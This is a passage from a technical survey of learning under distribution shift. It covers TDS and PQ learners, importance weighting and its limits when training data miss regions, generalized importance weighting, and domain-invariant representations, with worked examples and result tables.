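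Another method compares moments, the averages of products of a few features. The learner rejects if any moment differs noticeably between training and deployment. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. This works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials whose values are close on most training inputs. Klivans and colleagues use these methods to learn halfspaces, decision trees and several other classes when training inputs are Gaussian or uniform over strings of bits.

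Both training distributions cover the whole input space, so the results concern regions where training inputs are extremely rare, not literal support shift.

Comparing moments is too sensitive for many uses. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that a tiny shift can change some moment enough to make the learner reject everything. Their learner instead removes outliers. It looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger in deployment than in training, and rejects the inputs where the square is largest. Suppose training inputs are standard Gaussian, and 10% of deployment inputs have moved to x = 20. The average of x² rises from 1 to about 41. Rejecting inputs with x² above 16 removes all the shifted inputs and only about 0.006% of training inputs.

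Goel, Shetty and colleagues used this method to obtain TDS learners that accept moderate shifts, as well as the first PQ learners for halfspaces whose running time is not exponential in a power of the number of features. With d features, Gaussian training inputs and noiseless labels, the PQ learners run in time d^O(log 1/ε).

### The two models are equally hard

One can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by running it and accepting the test set if it rejects at most a 2ε fraction of the deployment inputs. Labelling the rejected inputs arbitrarily then gives a total error of at most 3ε. Without a shift, the PQ learner rejects at most an ε fraction, so the test set is accepted.

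Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove the reverse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showing that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution yields an efficient PQ learner. This direction seems much harder, because a TDS learner's rejection does not identify which inputs caused it.

If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier meets the PQ conditions without abstaining on any input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of deployment inputs from a batch of training inputs. Suppose it accepts batches of 100 training inputs 99% of the time and batches of 100 deployment inputs 49% of the time. Replacing the training inputs with deployment inputs one by one lowers the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points over 100 steps, so at least one step lowers it by half a point or more. Putting a new input in that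 position and running the learner therefore gives weak evidence about which distribution the input came from.

The algorithm combines many such weak tests into a branching program, which sends each input through a series of them and so divides the input space into regions. It runs the TDS learner again within each region, and stops dividing a region in one of three cases:

- The TDS learner accepts there, so the algorithm uses the classifier it returns.
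- Almost only deployment inputs reach the region, so the algorithm abstains. This costs few rejections in training.
- Almost only training inputs reach the region, so any label will do. This costs few errors in deployment.

Standard boosting, which combines weak tests by reweighting the data, would not be enough. The TDS learner might accept the reweighted data and return a classifier that is accurate on that data but not on the original deployment distribution.

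Because of this equivalence, the known hardness of PQ learning also applies to TDS learning. For halfspaces, finding a TDS learner that works for every training distribution is at least as hard as finding an ordinary learner for intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. When the paper appeared in May 2026, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm even for intersections of two. The problem remains hard even if every input is some distance from the boundary. Efficient TDS learning therefore needs assumptions about the training inputs even for halfspaces, unless the learner gets some other kind of information. Whether the two models are also equivalent for one fixed training distribution is still open.

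### Asking for labels

Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that label queries remove the obstacle for halfspaces. These queries let the learner choose inputs and obtain their correct labels before it receives any deployment inputs.

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and the labels are +1 and −1. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the +1 side. The learner draws random Gaussian points, asks for their labels, multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. With suitable scaling, this average ŵ approaches w. Once ŵ is within γ/3 of w, the learner labels a unit-length input x with the sign of ŵ·x if |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3, and abstains otherwise. The error in ŵ changes ŵ·x by at most γ/3, which is too little to change its sign, so every label the learner gives is correct.

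If most training inputs lie very close to the boundary, this would reject too many of them. So the algorithm first transforms the inputs to spread them out more evenly in all directions, which puts a reasonable share of them far enough from the boundary. It learns to label those and repeats the process on the rest. The whole procedure runs in polynomial time for any training distribution.

The queries work because they can cover inputs outside the training support, but someone has to be able to answer them. With photographs, a random point in the input space looks like noise, and no person could say whether it shows a cat or a dog.

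### Noisy labels and multiaccuracy

When no rule in the class is perfect, guarantees depend on the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule achieves. Let λ_p and λ_q be the two errors of that rule, and let opt_p be the lowest training error in the class. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, construct a PQ learner that rejects at most a share α of training inputs and whose error in deployment is at most

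λ_q + (λ_p + opt_p)/α + ε

If all three errors are 1%, this is 21% plus ε when α is 10%, and 11% plus ε when α is 20%. Dividing by α accounts for the possibility that deployment inputs concentrate on the few training inputs that the best rule gets wrong.

Their algorithm resembles the outlier removal of Goel, Shetty and colleagues, but it compares the polynomial averages separately for inputs that the trained classifier labels 0 and 1. This lets it use less accurate polynomial approximations. For DNFs of size s over d uniformly random bits, the running time for constant error falls from about d^√s to d^O(log² s).

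TDS learning with noisy labels had a different weakness. The standard definition allows an error of λ + opt_p + ε. Without a shift, λ is twice opt_p, so a learner may have three times the error of the best rule and still satisfy the definition. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term by changing what the learner must certify. For a classifier h and a class C, the shift multiaccuracy error is

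M(h) = max_{f∈C} { P_q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − P_p[f(x) ≠ y] }

A small M(h) means that h disagrees with each rule f in deployment at most slightly more often than f is wrong in training. In deployment, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong. When f is the rule with the smallest joint error, λ, the deployment error of h is therefore at most M(h) + λ. For example, suppose this f is wrong on 10% of training inputs and 4% of deployment inputs, and h disagrees with it on 12% of deployment inputs. If no other rule gives a larger difference, M(h) is 12% − 10% = 2%, λ is 10% + 4% = 14%, and the bound is 16%.

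M(h) involves no deployment labels, so a learner can estimate it and accept only when it is small. Stavropoulos proves that TDS learning under this standard is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, a broad family of algorithms therefore needs at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, while the best known method takes about d^(1/ε²).

The new measure also reflects labels that the training data do not determine. If two rules in the class fit the training data perfectly but give opposite labels throughout a missing region that has probability b at deployment, then M(h) is at least b/2, by the two-worlds argument. A learner with a tolerance below b/2 has to reject.

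## Importance weighting and the use of a few deployment labels

A classifier that abstains in the missing region avoids errors there but leaves those inputs unlabelled. If someone needs those labels, the classifier has to improve. The standard way to train for a shifted distribution is to apply importance weights to the training loss. Weighting alone cannot teach a classifier anything about the missing region, but a few labelled deployment examples can if some of them come from that region.

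### The weighting identity and its limit

The risk R(f) adds up ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) over all input-label pairs. Wherever p(x, y) is positive, we can multiply and divide by it:

ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) = w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) p(x, y), where w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y)

Integrating the right-hand side over the training support gives an average that training examples can estimate:

J(f) = E_p[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ_y ∫_{p>0} ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx

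If p is positive wherever q is positive, the integral covers every input that can occur in deployment, so J(f) = R(f) for every classifier f. This equality is called the importance-weighting identity. It still holds when the training support is wider than the deployment support, because the extra examples get weight zero.

With a missing region, the risk has a second part:

R(f) = J(f) + Σ_y ∫_{p=0} ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx

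Fang and colleagues prove that J(f) is then strictly below R(f) for every f. The proof requires a loss that is always positive, which makes the second part positive too. Cross-entropy qualifies because a network with finite logits never gives any class a probability of exactly 1. If the loss only counts mistakes, J(f) and R(f) are equal only when f makes no mistakes in the missing region.

Although J underestimates the risk R, minimising J would still minimise R if the second part were the same for every classifier. But the second part can differ greatly between classifiers with the same J, and the training data give no reason to prefer one of them.

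The true weights average 1 − b over the training distribution, where b is the deployment probability of the missing region. With b = 0.3 they average 0.7, and an average below 1 is a sign of the missing support. The usual estimators remove this sign. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Kernel mean matching keeps the average weight close to 1, and KLIEP fixes it at exactly 1. Both constraints are correct when the training support covers deployment, but they hide the shortfall when it does not.

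### Four squares

In an example from Fang and colleagues, inputs fall in a two-by-two grid of unit squares separated by narrow gaps. Each square has a single label, red or blue. Training inputs come only from the two squares on the left, where the top is red and the bottom is blue. Deployment inputs are spread evenly over all four. In the first version of the example, the right-hand squares repeat the pattern on the left. In the second version, they reverse it, which makes the grid a checkerboard.

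On the left, the training density is 1/2 and the deployment density is 1/4, so every training example has weight 1/2 in both versions. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change which classifier minimises it, so importance weighting is the same as ordinary training here. Every classifier that gets the left-hand squares right minimises J. The simplest one separates top from bottom with a horizontal line that continues into the right-hand side. In the first version this classifier is right everywhere. In the second it mislabels both right-hand squares, so its accuracy is 0.5 even though its weighted training error is zero.

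Fang and colleagues tried this with 200 training examples and four labelled deployment examples, one from each square. They used dynamic importance weighting, a form of the method for neural networks that re-estimates the weights throughout training. It used the four deployment examples only to set the weights. It did very well in the first version, but in the second it did worse than a network trained on the four examples alone. Their own method, which also trains on the two deployment examples from the right-hand squares, did well in both versions.

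The two versions are an instance of the two-worlds argument. Two labels from the right are enough to distinguish them, but only because each square has a single label. Success in the first version also depends on Fang and colleagues' assumption that the classifier extends its boundary in the simplest way, though J does not require it to.

### When the training density is very low

If a region lies inside the training support but almost no training examples come from it, the identity holds but a finite sample may be too small to use it. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

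n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. The table shows it for 1,000 training photographs of cats and dogs when half the deployment photographs were taken at night.

| Night photographs in training | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
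| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 250 | 8 |
| 0 | none | 1,000 |

Suppose, as before, that a classifier mislabels 2% of day photographs and 20% of night photographs, for a deployment error of 11%. If we estimate this error from 1,000 weighted photographs, only two of them taken at night, the day photographs contribute about 1 percentage point and each mislabelled night photograph adds 25. The estimate will therefore be close to 1%, 26% or 51%.

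In the last row the effective sample size returns to 1,000 because all the remaining weights are equal, so it does not identify the one case where weighting cannot work at all.

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Fang and colleagues used a cap of 50 in their experiments. With two night photographs, that cap raises the effective sample size from 8 to about 69, which makes the estimate more stable. But the night photographs then carry only a sixth of the total weight instead of half, so the estimate is for a deployment with too few night photographs.

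Another option is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training corresponds to λ = 0 and full weighting to λ = 1. With λ = 1/2, a weight of 250 becomes about 16. The best λ depends on things that are hard to know in advance, such as how noisy the labels are. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, therefore fit a linear regression for each of several values of λ and average the results. They prove that, when no linear model is exactly right, this average does as well with enough data as the best possible mixture of the regressions. When a linear model is exactly right, the average concentrates on values of λ near 0. Every λ then leads to the same coefficients with enough data, and large weights only add noise.

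A third option is the relative weight, q/(αq + (1 − α)p), which cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, a weight of 250 becomes about 9.7. In the missing region, where p = 0, the relative weight is 10, but there are no training examples to apply it to.

Importance weighting can work even when the weights have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs have density −log x. The weight is then also −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, but so slowly that it is only about 9 at x = 0.0001. The average squared weight is 2, so the effective sample size is about half the actual one. If the deployment density were 1/(2√x) instead, the weight at x = 0.0001 would be 50 and the average squared weight would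 be infinite. The paper assumes that the weight raised to some power greater than 2 has a finite average, which allows the first case and excludes the second.

Their method estimates the relative weight r, truncates it, and converts it back into an ordinary weight with

w = (1 − α) r / (1 − αr)

When r is near its maximum, a small error in r causes a large error in the converted weight. With α = 1/2, r = 1.96 gives a weight of 49, and r = 1.98 gives 99. Truncation limits these errors by keeping r far enough below 2. Liu and colleagues prove that regression with these weights can learn at close to the best possible rate if the relative weight is smooth and there are enough unlabelled inputs from both distributions. The theorem requires the ordinary weight to exist, so it covers regions where training inputs are extremely rare but not missing regions.

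### Estimating weights for a neural network

The densities are unknown, so the weights must be estimated from samples. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses the weights that bring the weighted training sample as close as possible to the deployment sample, as measured by a distance between distributions. When the relation between inputs and labels may also have changed, estimating w(x, y) requires some labelled deployment examples.

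This works poorly on raw images and better on a neural network's features. But we need the weights to train the network, and a trained network to estimate the weights. Dynamic importance weighting therefore alternates between estimating the weights and training the network on each small batch of examples. In its simplest form, it represents each example by its current loss and weights the training examples so that their losses are distributed like those of the deployment examples.

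This matching could backfire when the training data doesn't cover a region. Deployment examples from that region often have high losses, and matching them requires giving more weight to training examples with high losses, some of which may have wrong labels.

The weights may also have little effect on a large network. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* reports 2025 experiments that reproduce this earlier finding.

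In these 2025 experiments, weighting had a significant effect early in training. The effect later faded, probably because a flexible network eventually fits every training example, and its weighted loss is then close to zero whatever the weights are. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect, but only when the training classes were balanced.

### Generalized importance weighting

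Fang and colleagues extend the method to missing regions by using the labelled deployment examples in two ways. The examples inside the training support help to set the weights, and those outside it join the training set. Let b again be the deployment probability of the missing region, and define the weight on the covered part by

w_c(x, y) = q(x, y | covered) / p(x, y)

The numerator is the deployment density among covered examples only, which equals q(x, y)/(1 − b) there. The risk then splits exactly:

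R(f) = (1 − b) E_p[w_c(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)] + b E_q[ℓ(f(x), y) | missing]

We can estimate the first average from training examples and the second from deployment examples in the missing region. If no region is missing, b = 0 and the formula reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

Fang and colleagues write the first term with w = q/p instead of w_c. As written, the formula multiplies by the covered share, 1 − b, twice, because w already includes it. Suppose a classifier in the four-square example is wrong on 10% of inputs on the left and 30% on the right, so its risk is 20%. Their formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The mistake should not affect their experiments, because their algorithm estimates the weights from covered deployment examples alone, which produces w_c.

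The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the training data and fit a one-class support vector machine to its features.
2. Use this detector to sort the labelled deployment examples into covered and missing ones, and estimate b as the share of missing ones.
3. For each batch, estimate weights that match the training examples to the covered deployment examples. Fang and colleagues use dynamic importance weighting, but any weighting method would do.
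4. Update the network to reduce the weighted training loss, multiplied by 1 − b, plus the average loss on the missing examples, multiplied by b.

If 12 of 20 labelled deployment examples are in the missing region, those 12 make up 60% of the objective, or 5% each. Thousands of training examples share the other 40%.

### Results on three image collections

Fang and colleagues tested the method on the odd-even digit tasks, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, and the CIFAR-100 superclass task, which they call CIFAR-20.

 

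| Task | Training images | Deployment images | Deployment labels | Covered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even (wider) | Digits 0–3 | Digits 0–9 | 2 per digit | 40% |
| MNIST, odd or even (overlap) | Digits 0–3 | Digits 2–9 | 2 per digit | 25% |
| Color-MNIST, ten digits | Red digits | Red, green and blue digits | 2 per digit | 33% |
| CIFAR-20, 20 superclasses | 2 classes in each | All 5 classes in each | 10 per class | 40% |

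The next table gives the mean accuracy over five runs. Two of the baselines, CCSA and DANN, come from domain adaptation. CCSA uses the deployment labels to pull together the features of training and deployment examples that share a label. DANN trains features that a domain classifier cannot use to distinguish training examples from deployment examples.

| Method | MNIST (wider) | MNIST (overlap) | Color-MNIST | CIFAR-20 |
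|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment labels only | 78.9% | 79.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Training data first, then deployment labels | 88.3% | 86.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| Dynamic importance weighting | 80.5% | 75.1% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| DANN | 87.2% | 82.9% | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| CCSA | 94.4% | 88.8% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| Generalized importance weighting | 95.2% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 59.7% |

Ordinary weighting fails most clearly on the colour task. A classifier that was always right on red digits and guessed at random on green and blue ones would reach 40% accuracy. Dynamic importance weighting reached 39.5%, and three other reweighting methods scored between 38% and 40%. All four methods used the deployment labels only to choose weights for red digits and never trained on a green or blue one.

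Generalized importance weighting did best on three of the four tasks, and CCSA was slightly better on CIFAR-20. The gap between the two methods widened when Fang and colleagues added a second shift by cutting the number of odd training digits to a hundredth of the number of even ones. On the wider MNIST task, CCSA then fell to 72.7%, compared with 91.5% for generalized importance weighting. In these imbalanced experiments, though, they did not sort the deployment examples. They used every example in both terms and set b to 0.5, so the results provide little evidence about the sorting step.

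To find out how much sorting errors matter, they took the wider MNIST task with 20% of the training labels corrupted and moved some deployment examples to the wrong group at random.

| Share moved | Missing examples treated as covered | Covered examples treated as missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

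When in doubt, it is safer to treat an example as missing than as covered. A missing example treated as covered drops out of training, and its only effect is to distort the weights. If the mistake is the other way around, the example still contributes its correct label, and random mistakes of this kind make the objective noisier but leave it correct on average.

Sorting was easy on these benchmarks, where the detector's scores formed two separate peaks. It would be harder on the natural shifts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues could not classify as wholly in or out of support.

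### The need for labels from the missing region

The label sample also helped because Fang and colleagues took exactly two examples of every digit. If an operator instead labels 20 deployment images at random, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the six unseen digits does not appear among them. The classifier would then have no labelled example showing whether that digit is odd or even. A random sample may also contain no examples from a small region missing from the training data, in which case the method reduces to ordinary importance weighting without any warning.

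Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled sample must come from exactly the deployment distribution and cannot be very small. They also warn that the same few examples from the missing region serve as both training and validation data, which can make the classifier look better there than it is.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) return to the assumption that the training support covers deployment. They speed up dynamic importance weighting by replacing the full optimisation for each batch with a few small updates to the previous weights, which cut training time on ImageNet by more than 95%. They tested the method on class-prior shift and label noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels corrupted, one version reached 86.1% accuracy with 10 deployment labels and 87.1% with 1,000. A few deployment labels can therefore be enough to set the weights when the training support covers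 deployment. The faster method could also be used for the weighting step in generalized importance weighting.

### How much the weights contribute

In the wider MNIST task, every true w_c equals 1, because the digits 0 to 3 are equally common among training images and among covered deployment images. Generalized importance weighting then amounts to pooling the two sets of examples and giving extra weight to those from the missing region. Most of its advantage over ordinary weighting must come from training on those examples. Fang and colleagues did not include simple pooling as a baseline.

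*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* does include it. In this setting nobody labels individual examples. The learner instead receives two groups of examples and knows the share of positives in each, such as 80% and 20%. It has 5,000 training examples and between 100 and 300 deployment examples. The method minimises

β × (loss on deployment examples) + (1 − β) × (weighted loss on training examples)

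The method uses relative weights and does not separate deployment examples that the training data covers from those it doesn't. The table gives accuracies under support shift. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Images | Weighted | Pooled without weights | Deployment examples only | Training examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.8% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.2% | 95.5% | 95.3% | 91.6% |
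| CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 82.8% | 69.3% | 82.6% |

Weighting improved on pooling by less than a percentage point in each case. With more training data, pooling did slightly better than weighting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Weighting helped more when some training labels contradicted the deployment labels, raising accuracy on MNIST from 69.2% to 72.1%, but training on the deployment examples alone reached 73.3%.

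In theory, leaving out the sorting step gives the missing region too little weight. If the weights were exact, the first term would weight the whole deployment distribution by β, and the second would weight the covered part by 1 − β. The covered part would then get its full weight, but the missing region would get only β times its proper weight. With β = 0.1, errors there would count a tenth as much as they should. In the experiments, β was chosen with the help of a separate set of 200 deployment examples, which probably reduced the harm but doubled or tripled the number of deployment examples used in some settings.

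### Mapping deployment inputs onto the training data

A few labels can do more if they reveal how the two distributions are related. Wang and Schneider (2014), in *Flexible Transfer Learning under Support and Model Shift*, assume that a smooth transformation links deployment to training. They study regression, in which the label is a number. For each deployment input x with label y, they look for functions W, B, w and b such that

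x′ = W(x) x + B(x) and y′ = w(x) y + b(x)

where x′ falls among the training inputs and y′ is close to the label that a model trained on the original data predicts at x′. The few labelled deployment examples determine the functions. To label a new input, the method moves it to x′, predicts y′ there, and reverses the second transformation.

In their synthetic example, the training inputs are centred on 0 and have labels of about sin(2x + 1). The deployment inputs lie around 4 or 5, outside the range of the training inputs, and have labels sin(2(2x − 10) + 1) + 2. The transformation x′ = 2x − 10 and y′ = y − 2 maps the deployment data onto the training function. For example, the deployment input 5.2 moves to 0.4, where the training function gives sin(1.8), or about 0.97, and adding back the 2 gives a prediction of 2.97. With five labelled deployment examples, the method fitted the rest almost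 perfectly.

Wang and Schneider also predicted grape yields from vineyard photographs, transferring from one grape variety to another. The table gives root mean squared error, so lower values are better.

| Deployment labels | Smooth transformation | Deployment labels only | Both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,197 | 1,479 | 2,094 |
| 10 | 1,046 | 1,323 | 1,939 |
| 20 | 985 | 1,086 | 1,832 |
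| 30 | 960 | 937 | 1,663 |
| 70 | 860 | 804 | 1,399 |

The transformation helped most with 20 labels or fewer. With about 30 or more, a model that ignored the first variety did roughly as well or better. Pooling did badly throughout, unlike in the image experiments, presumably because similar-looking photographs of the two varieties correspond to different yields. Kernel mean matching, which reweights the training data without using deployment labels, had an error of 2,127.

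Generalized importance weighting makes no assumption about how the missing region relates to the training data, so it needs labels from every distinct part of the region. Wang and Schneider's method can work with fewer labels because each one helps estimate a transformation that applies everywhere. If the true change has a jump, the method may not recover that change, and a few labels may not be enough to detect the error.

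### Choosing which inputs to label

When labels are expensive, it makes sense to choose carefully which inputs to label. *Active Transfer Learning under Model Shift* (Wang, Huang and Schneider, 2014) combines transfer learning with active learning, in which the algorithm picks the next input for a person to label. The paper tests this combination on vineyard yields. It relies on covariate-shift methods that need the training inputs to cover the deployment inputs.

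Wang and Schneider removed that requirement. Their algorithm chooses the input whose label would most reduce the total variance of its predictions. If the farmer only wants to know the total harvest, the algorithm chooses the input whose label would most reduce the variance of the predictions' sum. Choosing inputs this way gave lower errors than choosing them at random, particularly for predictions about individual vines.

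The choice of which deployment inputs to label depends on the model's own uncertainty, which can be misleading in a region the training data doesn't cover. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, a 2025 paper on detecting damage from sensor data, makes both points.

According to the paper, a transferred model should choose more informative examples from the start than an untrained one would. But the same model can compound the bias in the sample. For example, a classifier that is confidently wrong about night photographs would be unlikely to select them for labelling. To counter this, the paper's method makes early predictions more uncertain.

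Selecting inputs by how unfamiliar they look avoids this problem because it does not depend on the classifier's confidence. An operator could label the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest for checking accuracy. The labelled examples would not be a random sample of deployment, so their proportions would give the wrong value of b in generalized importance weighting. But the one-class detector sorts examples by their inputs alone, so the operator can estimate b from unlabelled deployment inputs and label mostly inputs from the missing region. If some parts of that region are more likely to be chosen than others, dividing each example's loss by its probability of selection corrects the average, as long as every part had some chance of being selected.

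## Adapting with unlabelled deployment data

Labels from the missing region are expensive, but unlabelled deployment inputs usually arrive as soon as a classifier is in use. By the two-worlds argument, these inputs can help in the missing region only if we assume something that links them to the labelled examples. The most common assumption is that training and deployment inputs look alike once we ignore the right details.

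### Features with the same distribution

A photograph taken at night is darker than one taken by day, but a cat has the same shape in both. If a network reduced each photograph to features that described only shape, labels learned by day would also apply at night. A domain-invariant representation is a map φ from inputs to features, z = φ(x), that gives the features the same distribution in training and deployment. A classifier f then labels the features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the usual objective as

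training error of f(φ(x)) + α × distance between p(z) and q(z)

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) uses a domain classifier to measure the distance. For each batch of labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, it does the following:

1. The feature extractor φ computes features for every input.
2. The label classifier f and the extractor both change to reduce the classification loss on the training examples.
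3. The domain classifier changes to get better at telling training features from deployment features.
4. The extractor changes in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does all of these updates in one pass. It places a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative constant on the way back. The goal of training is what *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes as a saddle point, where the features help predict labels but no longer indicate which distribution an input came from.

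Adapting with unlabelled deployment data can work even when the training and deployment supports do not overlap. In one benchmark, the training images are plain handwritten digits and the deployment images show digits over colour photographs. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier networks reached over 55% accuracy from the training data alone, over 80% with unlabelled deployment images, and over 95% with deployment labels.

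The usual justification is the bound that Ben-David and colleagues examined, applied to features:

deployment error ≤ training error + discrepancy + joint error

Domain-adversarial training reduces the training error and the discrepancy but doesn't account for the joint error of the best single classifier, which nobody can measure without deployment labels. Johansson and colleagues prove that replacing inputs with features never increases the discrepancy or reduces the joint error. A feature extractor can therefore shrink the measurable part of the bound by increasing the joint error.

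### Matching features with the wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with one-dimensional inputs. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both sets correctly, so the joint error is zero.

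Now let φ add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every deployment input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the training features have label 1 above 0.5, while the deployment features have label 1 below it. Any label a classifier gives a feature is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two distributions, so the two error rates always add up to 1, and a classifier that makes no errors in training gets every deployment input wrong.

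Mapping each deployment input x to 2 − x would have succeeded. This also gives uniform features between 0 and 1, but it puts label 1 above 0.5, as in training. Both maps have zero training error and zero distance, so the objective has the same value for both.

Johansson and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when φ only selects a variable. Their inputs lie in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment inputs fill the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in training and deployment, and each predicts the training labels perfectly. The vertical coordinate also predicts every deployment label correctly, but the rule that links the horizontal coordinate to the label in training gives the wrong label for every deployment input.

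Discarding information can also change the relation between features and labels, even when the labelling rule for inputs stays the same. Suppose φ gives the same features to two kinds of image, one always labelled 1 and the other always 0. If 90% of these images have label 1 in training, the best classifier labels them all 1 and is wrong on 10%. If only 20% have label 1 in deployment, the same classifier is wrong on 80%.

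Johansson and colleagues include this loss in a bound of their own:

deployment error ≤ weighted training error + s + η

The weights are importance weights on the features, set to 1 wherever the training density is below a chosen cut-off. The term s is the extra probability that deployment places in those low-density regions, and η is the increase in error from discarded information. In the example with two kinds of image, η is 80% − 10% = 70%. η is zero if φ is invertible, meaning the features determine the input exactly. But an invertible φ also keeps the missing region separate from the training data, so it cannot reduce s. Reducing s requires discarding information, and without deployment labels there is no way to measure how much this increases the error.

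### Different class frequencies

Exact matching also forces errors when the class frequencies differ. Suppose cats make up half the training photographs and 80% of the deployment photographs, and the rest are dogs. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, the classifier must predict "cat" equally often in both. A classifier that makes no training errors predicts "cat" half the time, so at least 30% of the deployment photographs are cats that it labels as dogs.

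More generally, let c be the share of inputs that the classifier calls cats. The training error is at least the difference between c and 50%, and the deployment error is at least the difference between c and 80%. For any classifier of perfectly matched features, then,

training error + deployment error ≥ |p(cat) − q(cat)| = 0.3

This holds even if the original photographs were easy to classify. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a related lower bound on the total error, which also covers imperfect matches and rises as the match gets closer. With perfectly matched features and no training error, the deployment error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class frequencies. In the cat example this bound is below 0.04, so the simple count gives a much stronger result.

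The damage can appear late in training. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on new collections of digits rose quickly and then fell, while training accuracy kept improving. The fall was larger when the class frequencies differed more. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding it requires labelled deployment data.

Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from the deployment data but kept all ten in training. This leaves no gap in the training data's coverage, so ordinary training should do well. Domain-adversarial training got steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the deployment digits had photographs behind them, domain-adversarial training helped at first but eventually did no better than ordinary training. They then trained a new final classifier on the same features with deployment labels,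 and it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled deployment data. The features therefore still separated the digits, but matching had given some digits features that the original classifier assigned to others.

### Matching supports instead of densities

If cats become more common but look the same, their features can stay where they are, because the support has not changed. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, therefore match only the supports. They measure the mismatch by

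E_p[distance from z to the support of q] + E_q[distance from z to the support of p]

The support mismatch is zero exactly when the supports are equal. Suppose four training features are at 1, 1, 1 and 5, and four deployment features are at 1, 5, 5 and 5. Matching the distributions means moving two of the four points by 4 units each, but the support mismatch is already zero because each point has a counterpart at the same place in the other set.

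Distances between supports are hard to estimate when there are many features, so Tong and colleagues compare the outputs of a domain classifier instead. Its ideal output is p(z)/(p(z) + q(z)), which is 0 or 1 only where one of the densities is zero. If both densities stay within fixed positive limits on their supports, the feature supports match if and only if the output supports match. The algorithm compares each output with the nearest output from the other distribution and changes the extractor to bring them closer. A small batch covers only a little of the support, so the algorithm also keeps up to 1,000 earlier outputs from each distribution for comparison.

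They trained on handwritten digits from USPS and tested on digits from MNIST. The digits were equally common in training, but in deployment the frequency of the r-th most common digit was proportional to r^(−α). With α = 2, the most common digit made up about 65% of the images and the rarest about 0.65%. The table gives the median over five runs of the accuracy averaged over classes. The method in the third row reweights the classes while matching densities.

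| Method | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 72.9% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 97.8% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 57.8% |
| Reweighted matching (IWCDAN) | 98.0% | 96.7% | 91.3% | 77.5% |
| Support alignment | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 90.4% |

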